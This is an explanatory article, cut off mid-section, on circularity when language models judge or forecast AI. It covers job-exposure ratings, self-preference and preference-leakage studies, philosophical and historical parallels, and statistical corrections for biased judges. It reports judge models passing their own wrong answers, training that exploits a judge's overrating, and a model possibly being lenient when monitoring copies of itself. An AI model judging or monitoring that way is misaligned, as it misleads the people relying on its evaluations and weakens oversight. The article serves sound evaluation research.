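# Using AI systems to evaluate or forecast their own impacts, and the problem of circularity

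## How an AI's judgement of AI can be circular

Researchers, companies and governments now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to mark other models' answers, rate which jobs AI could speed up, estimate how many hours AI saves, forecast AI progress and test new models for dangerous behaviour. They do this mostly because a model can rate thousands of items for far less than a panel of experts would cost. The problem is that AI is then both the thing being measured and part of the measuring instrument.

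In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) used nine language models to estimate how exposed British jobs are to generative AI. They paired 44 work activities from a national survey of workers with each of 25 groups of occupations. For each of the 1,100 pairs, every model estimated how likely it was that AI could cut the time the task takes by at least a quarter. The models were in effect estimating how useful they and similar models would be. There are no known correct answers to check these estimates against, and the results depended heavily on the choice of model. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent with one model to 38 per cent with another.

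A language model that scores, compares or labels something in this way is a judge model, or a grader when it marks answers. The rubric is the written criteria it has to apply, which here are the 25 per cent threshold and the definitions around it. Ground truth is a record of the right answer or the real outcome that somebody obtained without the judge under test, such as stopwatch readings from workers doing the task with and without AI. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel ratings agree with one another, and validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. A second set of ratings is enough to check reliability, but checking validity requires some access to the truth, which people usually lack when they turn to a judge model.

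### Five ways in

An assessment becomes circular when the thing being assessed affects the score other than through its real quality, or when the score then changes that thing. This can happen in at least five ways, which need different remedies.

In the simplest case, a model judges its own output. Suppose a model learned a wrong drug dose in training. If it gives that dose in an answer and is then asked to grade the answer, it marks the dose correct because it relies on the same mistaken association both times. Style can also bias the grade, less noticeably, if the model tends to give high scores to the kind of phrasing it tends to produce. Researchers call this bias self-preference and have measured it in several models.

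Using a different model as the judge helps less if the two models share a family or training data. Developers often build a new model with the data and methods of the last one, and some train small models directly on a larger model's answers. An error, such as a wrong drug dose, can pass from one model to the next this way. Models from rival companies can share errors too, because they learn from much of the same public text.

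Training text causes a separate problem when a language model judges AI itself, because the model may simply repeat public beliefs about AI. Henseke and colleagues point out that this text probably includes the academic and policy discussion that defined "AI exposure". When someone asks a model whether AI can do a paralegal's work, the answer may summarise what people have written about AI and paralegals. This can happen even when the model isn't assessing any model's output. Newer models' training text also records how people already use AI, so their ratings may reflect present use when the question was about what the technology could do.

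Circularity can arise in a fourth way, through training. Developers commonly have a judge model score candidate answers, then adjust the model under training towards the answers that scored well. Over many rounds, this reinforces good answers, but also anything the judge wrongly scores as good, such as length or a confident tone. If the developer then evaluates the finished model with the same kind of judge, the score rises for both reasons, and nobody can tell from the score how much of the gain is real. This can happen even if the judge is unrelated to the model and quite accurate on ordinary text, because training pushes the model towards answers that the judge overrates.

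An AI's assessment can change the outcome it describes. A widely read rating that AI can do most of a translator's job may put students off translation and lead employers to hire fewer translators. A later study of vacancies will then seem to confirm the rating. A forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks may instead prompt defences that prevent them, making the forecast false. Human forecasters have always had this problem, but it is greater with AI because very many people put their questions to the same few models.

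These kinds of circularity can occur together. A developer might use an older model's scores to train a new model, then use the same older model to grade the new one and publish the result. Customers who see the result might buy the new model, and their purchases would be counted the next year as evidence that it is useful.

### Why more judges do not settle it

The usual response to an unreliable judge is to hire several. Henseke and colleagues give an equation that shows how far this goes. In words:

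rating = true value + shared error + error particular to the rater + noise

Shared error is common to every model on the panel. Rater-specific error is one model's systematic bias, though models from the same vendor or version may share some of it. Noise is error specific to one model's rating of one item, including error from the randomness in how the model generates text.

Suppose the true exposure of a task is 30 on a scale of 100, and every model overrates it by 10. Suppose also that the errors particular to each rater have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 6, and the noise has one of 9. Independent errors combine by their squares, so a single rating has a standard deviation of √(6² + 9²), or about 10.8. Averaging nine independent raters divides this by √9, to about 3.6, but the average still centres on 40 because all the models overrate the task by the same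 amount.

A researcher who saw only the ratings would report 40, give or take about 7, a range that excludes the true value of 30. With a hundred raters, the margin would shrink to about 2 but the estimate would be no closer to 30, so the researcher would be more confident in a wrong answer.

Even the spread of 3.6 depends on the raters being independent. If all nine came from one vendor and had the same vendor error, only the noise would average out, and the spread of the mean would be √(36 + 81/9), about 6.7. Running one model nine times helps even less, because repeated runs average out only the randomness in how it generates text. Any other error specific to how that model rates that item stays in the mean.

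The five routes affect different parts of this equation. Self-preference is mostly error specific to each rater, so adding judges from other developers dilutes it. Judges from the same model family have correlated errors, so a panel of them contains fewer effectively independent judges than it has members. Public beliefs about AI add to the shared error. Training against a judge increases the error of that judge, and of any similar judge, as training continues. An assessment that alters the outcome changes the true value, and more care with the raters can't compensate for that.

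A high reliability figure does not rule out errors that the models share. One common measure of reliability is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between items (here, jobs) rather than between raters. If one rating has reliability r, the mean of k comparable ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Henseke and colleagues report 0.75 for a single model and 0.96 for the average of nine, which matches the formula. But the calculation counts an error common to all nine models as a difference between jobs, and the ratings alone cannot separate that error from the truth.

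An error that the raters share can raise reliability while making the ratings less accurate. Suppose the true exposure of tasks varies with a standard deviation of 15, and the raters' own errors and noise are as before. One rating then has a reliability of 225/342, or 0.66, and correlates with the truth at 0.81. Now suppose the shared error varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10, unrelated to the truth, perhaps because newspapers write about AI and some kinds of work far more than others. Reliability rises to 325/442, or 0.74, because the models make the same mistakes, but the correlation with the truth drops to 0.71. Trusting only the ranking of the tasks, and not the level of the scores, doesn't solve this, because an error that is larger for much-discussed tasks changes the ranking, unlike a constant error of +10.

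Using several models is still worthwhile, but it is a limited check. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) scored jobs for AI exposure by having three open models rate each task, in order to limit hallucinations (statements a model makes up). This helps catch one model's invention, but not an error common to all three. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) had seven models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, then calibrated the scores to the users of one AI platform. Calibration adds evidence from outside the models, along with whatever is unusual about that platform's users. It shifted measured exposure towards better-paid occupations, and the paper releases the uncalibrated scores as well. The paper's largest difference from the standard 2023 scores came from how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. That is a choice about what "exposed" should mean, which data cannot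 settle, and the validity of the scores depends partly on it.

Evidence from humans can share the errors of the AI judges it is used to check, so it is a reliable check only if its errors are unrelated to theirs. Henseke and colleagues describe how comparing models' exposure scores with workers' own reports of using AI could mislead. Public talk about AI and problem-solving might raise the models' scores for problem-solving. The same talk might lead workers to call their problem-solving software "AI" while overlooking the AI that corrects their grammar. Scores and reports would then match partly because the same talk influenced both. This would require the models to share an error and the workers' reporting errors to run in the same direction, and neither can be measured from the scores and reports alone.

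### Alston: can a source vouch for itself?

Philosophers were debating this kind of circularity before language models existed. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious method is to establish a track record by collecting many beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and counting how many were true. But every such check relies on the senses at some point. If somebody believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, someone has to check by looking out of the window or at a photograph of the view.

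Alston distinguished the track-record argument from an ordinary circular argument. A logically circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, which makes it worthless. The premises of the track-record argument are all about goldfinches and trees, and "perception is reliable" appears only as the conclusion. The argument is still circular because the person making it has to trust perception in practice to accept the premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

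Suppose a perceptual belief is justified as long as it arises from experience in the normal way and there is no strong reason against it. Alston concluded that a person can then be justified in believing each premise without first showing that perception is reliable, and the premises can support the conclusion that it is. But the argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because that person will not accept the premises. Backing every premise with a further argument does not solve the problem, since that soon leads to logical circularity. Alston thought this limit applied to all human belief and was no reason to despair.

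In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he conceded that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record will show that too. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the worry with a driver called Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. Each time it reads "F", she notes that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge has never been wrong. Even if the gauge is excellent, she seems to have learned nothing about its reliability.

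Nobody would openly test a judge model using its own verdicts as the answer key, but using a closely related model's verdicts is nearly as circular and much easier to overlook.

Alston's argument supports judge models less than it supports the senses. He tolerated circularity for what he called basic sources, where any otherwise good argument for the source has to draw on the source itself. A judge model is not basic, because people can mark the same answers, run the code or time the task. Where such evidence is available, relying on a circular argument is not justified. Alston also required that there be no strong reason to the contrary, and measured self-preference is such a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one account on which circular arguments fail because they cannot remove a doubt once there are grounds for it. On that account, circularity is tolerable until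 someone has reason to distrust the judge, and after that more verdicts from the same judge do not help.

### Chang: the first thermometers

For questions with no answer key, the history of measurement is more useful than epistemology. In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang asked how anyone could have known that a thermometer was right before there was a trusted thermometer to compare it with. NYU's lecture notes on the book explain that temperature is not directly observable, so one infers it from something that is, such as the volume of mercury. That inference requires a law connecting the two, but testing the law would require already knowing the temperature.

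This was a practical problem because different thermometers gave different readings. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers were set to match at 0 and 100 degrees, the alcohol one would read 44 and the water one 26 when the mercury one read 50. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid was most accurate by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. When the calculation gave 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury came closest. But the calculation assumed that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected that the mixtures proved little until someone established this.

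In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault set a less demanding test. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is any good, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test, since when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another kind read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities passed, staying within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340 degrees.

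Regnault's test checks reliability. It can disqualify an instrument, which is valuable, but passing it does not show that the readings are true. Granados Mateo notes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown air thermometers to be more consistent, not ultimately correct. Chang also recognized that agreement is weak evidence. Critics of Josiah Wedgwood's shrinking clay pieces preferred rival methods for measuring furnace heat, and Chang wrote, in a line quoted in the NYU notes, that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

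In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* (2023), Chang explains that thermometry progressed because people used a standard they knew was imperfect to build something that could correct it. They started from the feeling of hot and cold, and accepted the first glass tubes of liquid because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Then they noticed that the same lukewarm bucket feels cold to a hand fresh from hot water and warm to a hand fresh from cold water, while the tube gives one reading. From then on they trusted the tube over the hand. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration and does not claim that it always works. Sometimes successive corrections converge on something stable enough to build on, and sometimes, as with alchemy, they reach a dead end and people have to start again from somewhere else.

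This is encouraging for judge models up to a point, because it means a judge can be worth using without being perfect or independently certified from the outset. Another example from Chang, the electron microscope, suggests a procedure. Scientists first accepted electron microscopes because their images matched those of good optical microscopes, and only then relied on them for details that no optical microscope could show. Similarly, researchers can test a judge model on questions that have ground truth, then carefully extend it to questions that do not.

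The comparison between a judge model and a thermometer is weakest on independence. Mercury's expansion doesn't depend on what people have written about heat, so when the thermometer agreed with touch, that was evidence about the water. A judge model, however, learned from human writing. When it agrees with human raters about AI, some of the agreement may be inherited from them, and there may be no independent evidence to correct the errors they share. Evidence that doesn't depend on that writing, such as whether a program runs or how long a job took, is therefore much more useful here than another opinion.

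Where that evidence is missing, researchers can at least include the shared error in the margin of error. Ritson and Staley (2020), in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, discuss a related problem in particle physics, where a measurement can depend on an assumption that its own result bears on. They address it by evaluating uncertainty. In the worked example, a researcher who cannot rule out a shared error of 15 points in either direction should treat the average of 40 as consistent with a true value anywhere from 25 to 55, before allowing for any noise. Adding more models to the panel would not narrow that range.

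## Chatbots grading chatbot answers: do they favour their own?

Self-preference is easier to test for than the other kinds of circularity. Researchers can have a chatbot mark its own and others' answers to mathematics or programming problems, then compare its marks with the correct answers. Several teams have done this, and they disagree about how much of the apparent bias is real.

### How a model judge works

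A typical judge model receives a prompt containing a question, two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction to act as an impartial judge. The prompt does not identify the models that wrote the answers. The judge must reply with A, B, or T for a tie. Some researchers record only the letter, while others record the probability the model assigns to each letter, so a verdict can be 70 per cent for A.

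Many judges tend to favour the first answer they see, or the second, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. If a judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, and a common rule counts this as a tie. If it picks an answer in one run and calls a tie in the other, the answer it picked wins.

The researcher repeats this over a fixed set of questions. Two popular sets are AlpacaEval, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and a leaderboard ranks models by win rate. Other judges score one answer at a time, for instance from 0 to 10, or work through a rubric of yes-or-no questions.

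The practice spread after Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, in 2023. They compared verdicts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with verdicts from human raters. GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 80 to 85 per cent of comparisons, and the raters agreed with one another in 81 to 82 per cent, according to figures quoted in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

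Agreement this high does not rule out self-preference. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and people think each model won 50. The judge could agree with people on 85 questions and still pick its own answer on the other 15, which would raise its win rate from 50 to 65 per cent. If its mistakes were split evenly between the two models, its win rate would barely change.

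### Is the preference deserved?

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models compare summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. This also matters for AI monitoring, because a model that can recognise its own text might be too lenient when monitoring copies of itself. But news summaries have no answer key, and a model that writes better summaries than another should prefer its own. A test that only measures how often models choose their own summaries would count this justified preference as bias.

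In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing tasks with right answers. They used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and a set of short programming tasks whose solutions they checked by running the code. Their judges were eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of size). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

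Models that solved tasks more accurately also judged answers more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. They also chose their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. When Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct about 97 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues call a model's preference for its own correct answer legitimate self-preference.

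Harmful self-preference means choosing one's own wrong answer over a right one, and the large models did worse on this measure than the small ones. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it chose its own answer in 86 per cent of cases in mathematics, 73 per cent in factual knowledge and 63 per cent in programming. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so in 33, 30 and 44 per cent of cases.

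A judge can score badly on this measure even when nearly all its votes for itself are legitimate. Suppose a strong judge and a weaker model differ on 100 problems, and the judge has the right answer to 94. It votes for itself on 92 of those 94, and on 5 of the 6 it got wrong. Then 95 per cent of its votes for itself are legitimate, but its harmful rate is 83 per cent, and its win rate is 97 per cent when it should be 94. The harm to a leaderboard is small if the judge is rarely wrong, but much larger on hard questions, where people most want help with marking.

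The 86 per cent figure is also less reliable than it seems, because it gives all seven opponents equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but these were weak models that could have solved only a few of the problems it got wrong. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the rates were 53 and 50 per cent.

### When another model makes the mistake

Even when researchers know the right answers, a confound remains. A model that cannot solve a problem probably cannot mark it well either, and may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to separate such errors from self-preference.

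They started with questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's answer. For each one they found another model that had also lost to the reference, and had the judge compare that model's losing answer with the same reference answer. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference. An invented example with four questions shows how this works:

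| Question the judge got wrong | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65% | +5 |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Average | 55% | 50% | +5 |

Under the older measure, harmful self-preference would be 55 per cent. But this judge gives another model's wrong answers 50 per cent of the vote, so only 5 points depend on whose answer it was. With four questions, those 5 points could easily be chance, so Roytburg and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance.

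They repeated four earlier studies in this way, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51 per cent of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant. An "example" seems to mean one judge on one dataset, such as Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, since a similar share of these pairings in the paper's main results, 28 of 54, stayed significant.

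The paper also gives a figure of 89.6 per cent, which it describes in three incompatible ways. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference covered by the examples that stay significant, which makes the bias sound mostly real. In the conference's plain-language summary, it is the share of reported instances with no sign of true self-preference. In the body of the paper, it is the share of measured self-preference that the judge's general uncertainty explains, leaving 10.4 per cent that may be real bias.

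The account in the body of the paper fits the data. In the invented table, self-preference drops from 55 to 5, or by 91 per cent. Across the paper's 50 experiments outside news summarisation, the same percentage drop averages almost exactly 89.6 per cent. Some of those drops exceed 100 per cent because the judge voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own, and these raise the average.

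Individual models also differ widely from the average. In the repeat of Panickssery's study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more of the vote than their own. That is the opposite of self-preference, although the other models were all newer than the judges, so their losing summaries may have been better. By contrast, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own answers by 20 points in mathematics, though on only 20 questions, and by 19 points in factual knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own by 23 points in factual knowledge. These results still support Chen's finding that large models are more biased when they are wrong, but the effect is much smaller.

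All of this assumes that the other model's wrong answer is about as bad as the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues tested this assumption by using only the two models closest to the judge in ability. Averaged over mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 13 points to 8, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 12 to 4. So some of the remaining bias may also come from imperfect matching.

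A judge that passes this test can still mark its own work too generously. In the invented table, it gives its own wrong answers 55 per cent of the vote, and those are the errors it is least able to spot. Like the model with the wrong drug dose, it may approve the same errors in any answer, but they occur most often in its own. Hiding the author's identity does not help, because the judge would still need to know the right answer to spot these errors.

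### Yes-or-no rubrics and evenly matched answers

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether specific yes-or-no questions leave less room for bias than a vote for the better answer. They used twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some questions concerned simple instructions, such as whether an answer avoided commas. Others asked whether a program would pass a particular test, which can be checked by running the program. The researchers divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

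On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were statistically clear. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. The ratio can be this large because GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97 per cent of the time and rarely passed another model's failure. For example, the ratio would be 20 if GPT-5 passed 1 per cent of other models' failures and 20 per cent of its own.

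GPT-5 also writes better programs than most of the other models, so its errors may be subtler and harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it was zero. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group, so subtle errors could explain much of its apparent bias.

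They ran a control close to Roytburg's on medical conversations, counting only criteria that both GPT-5 and a rival had failed. GPT-5 was still 30 per cent more likely to wrongly pass its own answer than GPT-oss-120B's, and 46 per cent more likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Overall, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4 to 5 points out of 100, which could change the order of the leading models. This evidence is weaker than that from code, because the answer key was a majority vote of five language models.

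Their results also give some support to the link with self-recognition. Across nine open models, the ratio on code was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it did not identify.

Answers to open-ended questions can't be checked by running a program, so Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers of equal quality, between which a fair judge should have no preference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twenty other models' answers to 100 questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and the researchers counted a vote for itself only if it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they took pairs of equal answers by other models, picked one answer from each pair in advance, and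 counted how often the judge chose it both times.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43, an excess of 31 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an excess of 23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, choosing its own only 19 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had no clear preference. All three groups included models that could reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, so a model can be good at judging answers and still be biased.

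It is doubtful that the "equal" answers were equal in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 just over half the time. If both models score LongCat's answers too low, LongCat's preference for them is justified. However, when three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers into groups of equal quality, their groups matched the automatic method's in 80 per cent of pairs.

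Yang and colleagues' baseline cannot remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although they also believe it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, with a different answer named each time, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes. This corrects for judges whose choices change with the order. But a judge that prefers and writes long answers will still appear to favour itself, even if it would favour any other model that writes long answers just as much.

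### Judges that favour their students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model favours its students, meaning smaller models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

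The preference leakage score is based on how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60 per cent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 per cent when Gemini does. The average is 50 per cent, so the excess is 10/50, or 20 per cent. The score is the average of this excess for the two teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 24 per cent with one of the small models and 28 per cent with the other. If both teachers are equally biased, a score of 24 per cent means that a student wins about 62 per cent of the time when its own teacher judges and 38 per cent when the other does.

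The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. This does not prove that either judge is fair, because the score only measures differences between the two. If both favoured GPT-4o's student by the same amount, the score would also be zero.

The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges, the score fell from 24 to 9 per cent. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, older models from the same families, it was 3 per cent. Training a second student on the first student's answers reduced the bias much less, and the original teachers still favoured these "grandstudents" with scores of 19 to 22 per cent. Mixing answers from people or other models into the training data also reduced the bias, but Li and colleagues found no threshold for the teacher's share of the data below which it disappeared.

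Recognition does not seem to explain this, because the teachers did no better than guessing when the researchers tested whether they could pick out their own students' answers. Yet 82 per cent of the time, a small text classifier could tell which of the three teachers had trained a student. The students' answers evidently carry traces of their teacher's style, and the teachers' votes shift with these traces even though the teachers cannot identify their own students.

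Developers seldom publish what they trained a model on, so someone who chooses a judge from a different company often can't tell whether the judge's outputs were used to train the model it is grading.

### How much bias the remedies leave

Researchers have tried several remedies but measured bias in different ways, so this table shows what each remedy changed, not which works best.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
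|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | Qwen2.5-32B's votes for its own wrong code (Chen and colleagues) | 50% | 30% |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Qwen2.5-7B's excess votes for itself in mathematics (Roytburg and colleagues) | 9 points | 19 points |
| Majority vote of five model families | Wrong passes for GPT-5's code, relative to unrelated models' code (Pombal and colleagues) | 20 times | 4 times |
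| Separate votes on five qualities | LongCat-Flash-Chat's excess votes for itself (Yang and colleagues) | 31 points | 9 points |
| Rewriting answers to remove style | Leakage score for GPT and Gemini (Li and colleagues) | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Calibrating verdicts on separate data | Excess errors in favour of GPT-4's students (Li and colleagues) | 17.8 points | 7.3 points |

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge to reason before it gives a verdict, but the evidence for this has weakened. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first reduced harmful self-preference on all three tasks, especially in models built for long reasoning. One such model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, chose its own wrong code only 5 per cent of the time. When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted their baseline, reasoning lowered the remaining self-preference for all five judges in factual knowledge but raised it for three of them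 in mathematics. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning in GPT-5. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but raised the self-preference ratio on simple instructions from about 1 to 1.6.

Using judges from other families worked better on code. In the five-family vote, GPT-5 cast only one of the five votes on its own programs, and the ratio fell from 20 to 4. The other four judges came from different families, so much of the remaining factor of 4 probably comes from errors that are hard for any model to spot. On simple instructions, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

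The panel's judges also shared errors that averaging cannot remove. Pombal and colleagues looked at the criteria that every model's output failed. The right verdict on these is always "fail", so if the judges agree more than chance would predict about which outputs to pass, they must be making the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.15 on code and 0.31 on simple instructions. It remains unclear how much a panel gains from mixing model families rather than just adding judges. The researchers ran a regression on 2,497 possible panels, but it predicts the average bias of the members judging alone, not the bias of the panel's vote.

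Yang and colleagues had the judge vote separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5 per cent across four models, but the reduction was 70 per cent for LongCat and averaged less than a fifth for the other three. Removing style also had uneven results. It roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, but for Llama and Gemini the score only fell from 18.8 to 14.6 per cent.

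Li and colleagues found that when judges favour their student models, changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers makes the bias slightly worse, while reasoning reduced it from 17.8 points to 15.6. Calibration on a separate set of comparisons worked best but still left a bias of 7.3 points. Measuring the bias required human labels, which researchers can also use to correct a judge's scores statistically.

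## Correcting a model judge with a small set of human labels

A judge that marks answers right or wrong can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. Suppose 500 of a model's 1,000 answers are right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 450 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is 60 per cent, although only 50 per cent of the answers are right.

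Anyone who knows both error rates can undo this. The answers that pass are a mixture of right and wrong ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.3/0.6, which is 0.5.

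Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges and showed that a judge with the error rates above overrates any model whose true rate is below 75 per cent and underrates any model whose true rate is higher. Such a judge also shrinks a real gap of 10 points between two models to 6 in the raw scores.

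Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of answers and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. Errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected score, and the formula magnifies them because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

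In the example, J is 0.6. With human labels for 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected rate has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 points. If people had labelled 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points, so using the judge made the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues calculate that, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent before the correction can beat human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50 per cent, where the judge helps most. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. None was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

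### When the judge's errors depend on the model

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the answers it is scoring. Self-preference breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on all models, but its specificity is 0.7 on most models and 0.5 on its own family, whose wrong answers it passes more often. A model from that family with a true rate of 0.5 has an observed rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.70. If the researcher corrects this with the specificity measured on other models, the estimate is (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 0.67, instead of 0.5.

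An equally good but unrelated model gets a corrected score of 0.50. The two models' raw scores differ by 10 points, and the correction widens the gap to 17 because dividing by J magnifies the effect of the favouritism. With a specificity of 0.5, measured on the family's own answers, the formula gives 0.2/0.4, which is the correct value of 0.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points lower (95 per cent interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

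Self-preference does not explain this, because the raw scores of a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the model from its own family behind, by 11.5 points. Error rates can evidently differ between models for reasons unrelated to family. Even with an unrelated judge, then, it isn't safe to reuse one model's error rates for another, and researchers need human labels for each model they judge.

Even a check for differing error rates can miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally good, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. Evaluators may also be tempted to choose whichever correction gives the result they prefer. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing a judge's scores state whether they are corrected, how many labels the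 correction used and which models' answers those labels covered. They should also report J for each model, with an interval, and make a weaker claim when J is low or varies.

Labels for every model are expensive, so some researchers correct for groups of answers instead. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats family bias as overconfidence in one identifiable group, the answers written by models in the judge's own family, and adjusts the judge's stated confidence for many such groups at once. This should help with favouritism towards a whole family, but it would help less with a case like Gemma's in biology unless the method could identify the answers that caused the problem.

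### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists who have many cheap machine predictions and few real measurements. For a model judge it works like this. The judge scores a large number of answers, and people label a small random sample that the judge has scored too. The researcher then subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from its average score overall:

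estimate = average judge score − average of (judge score − human label) in the labelled sample

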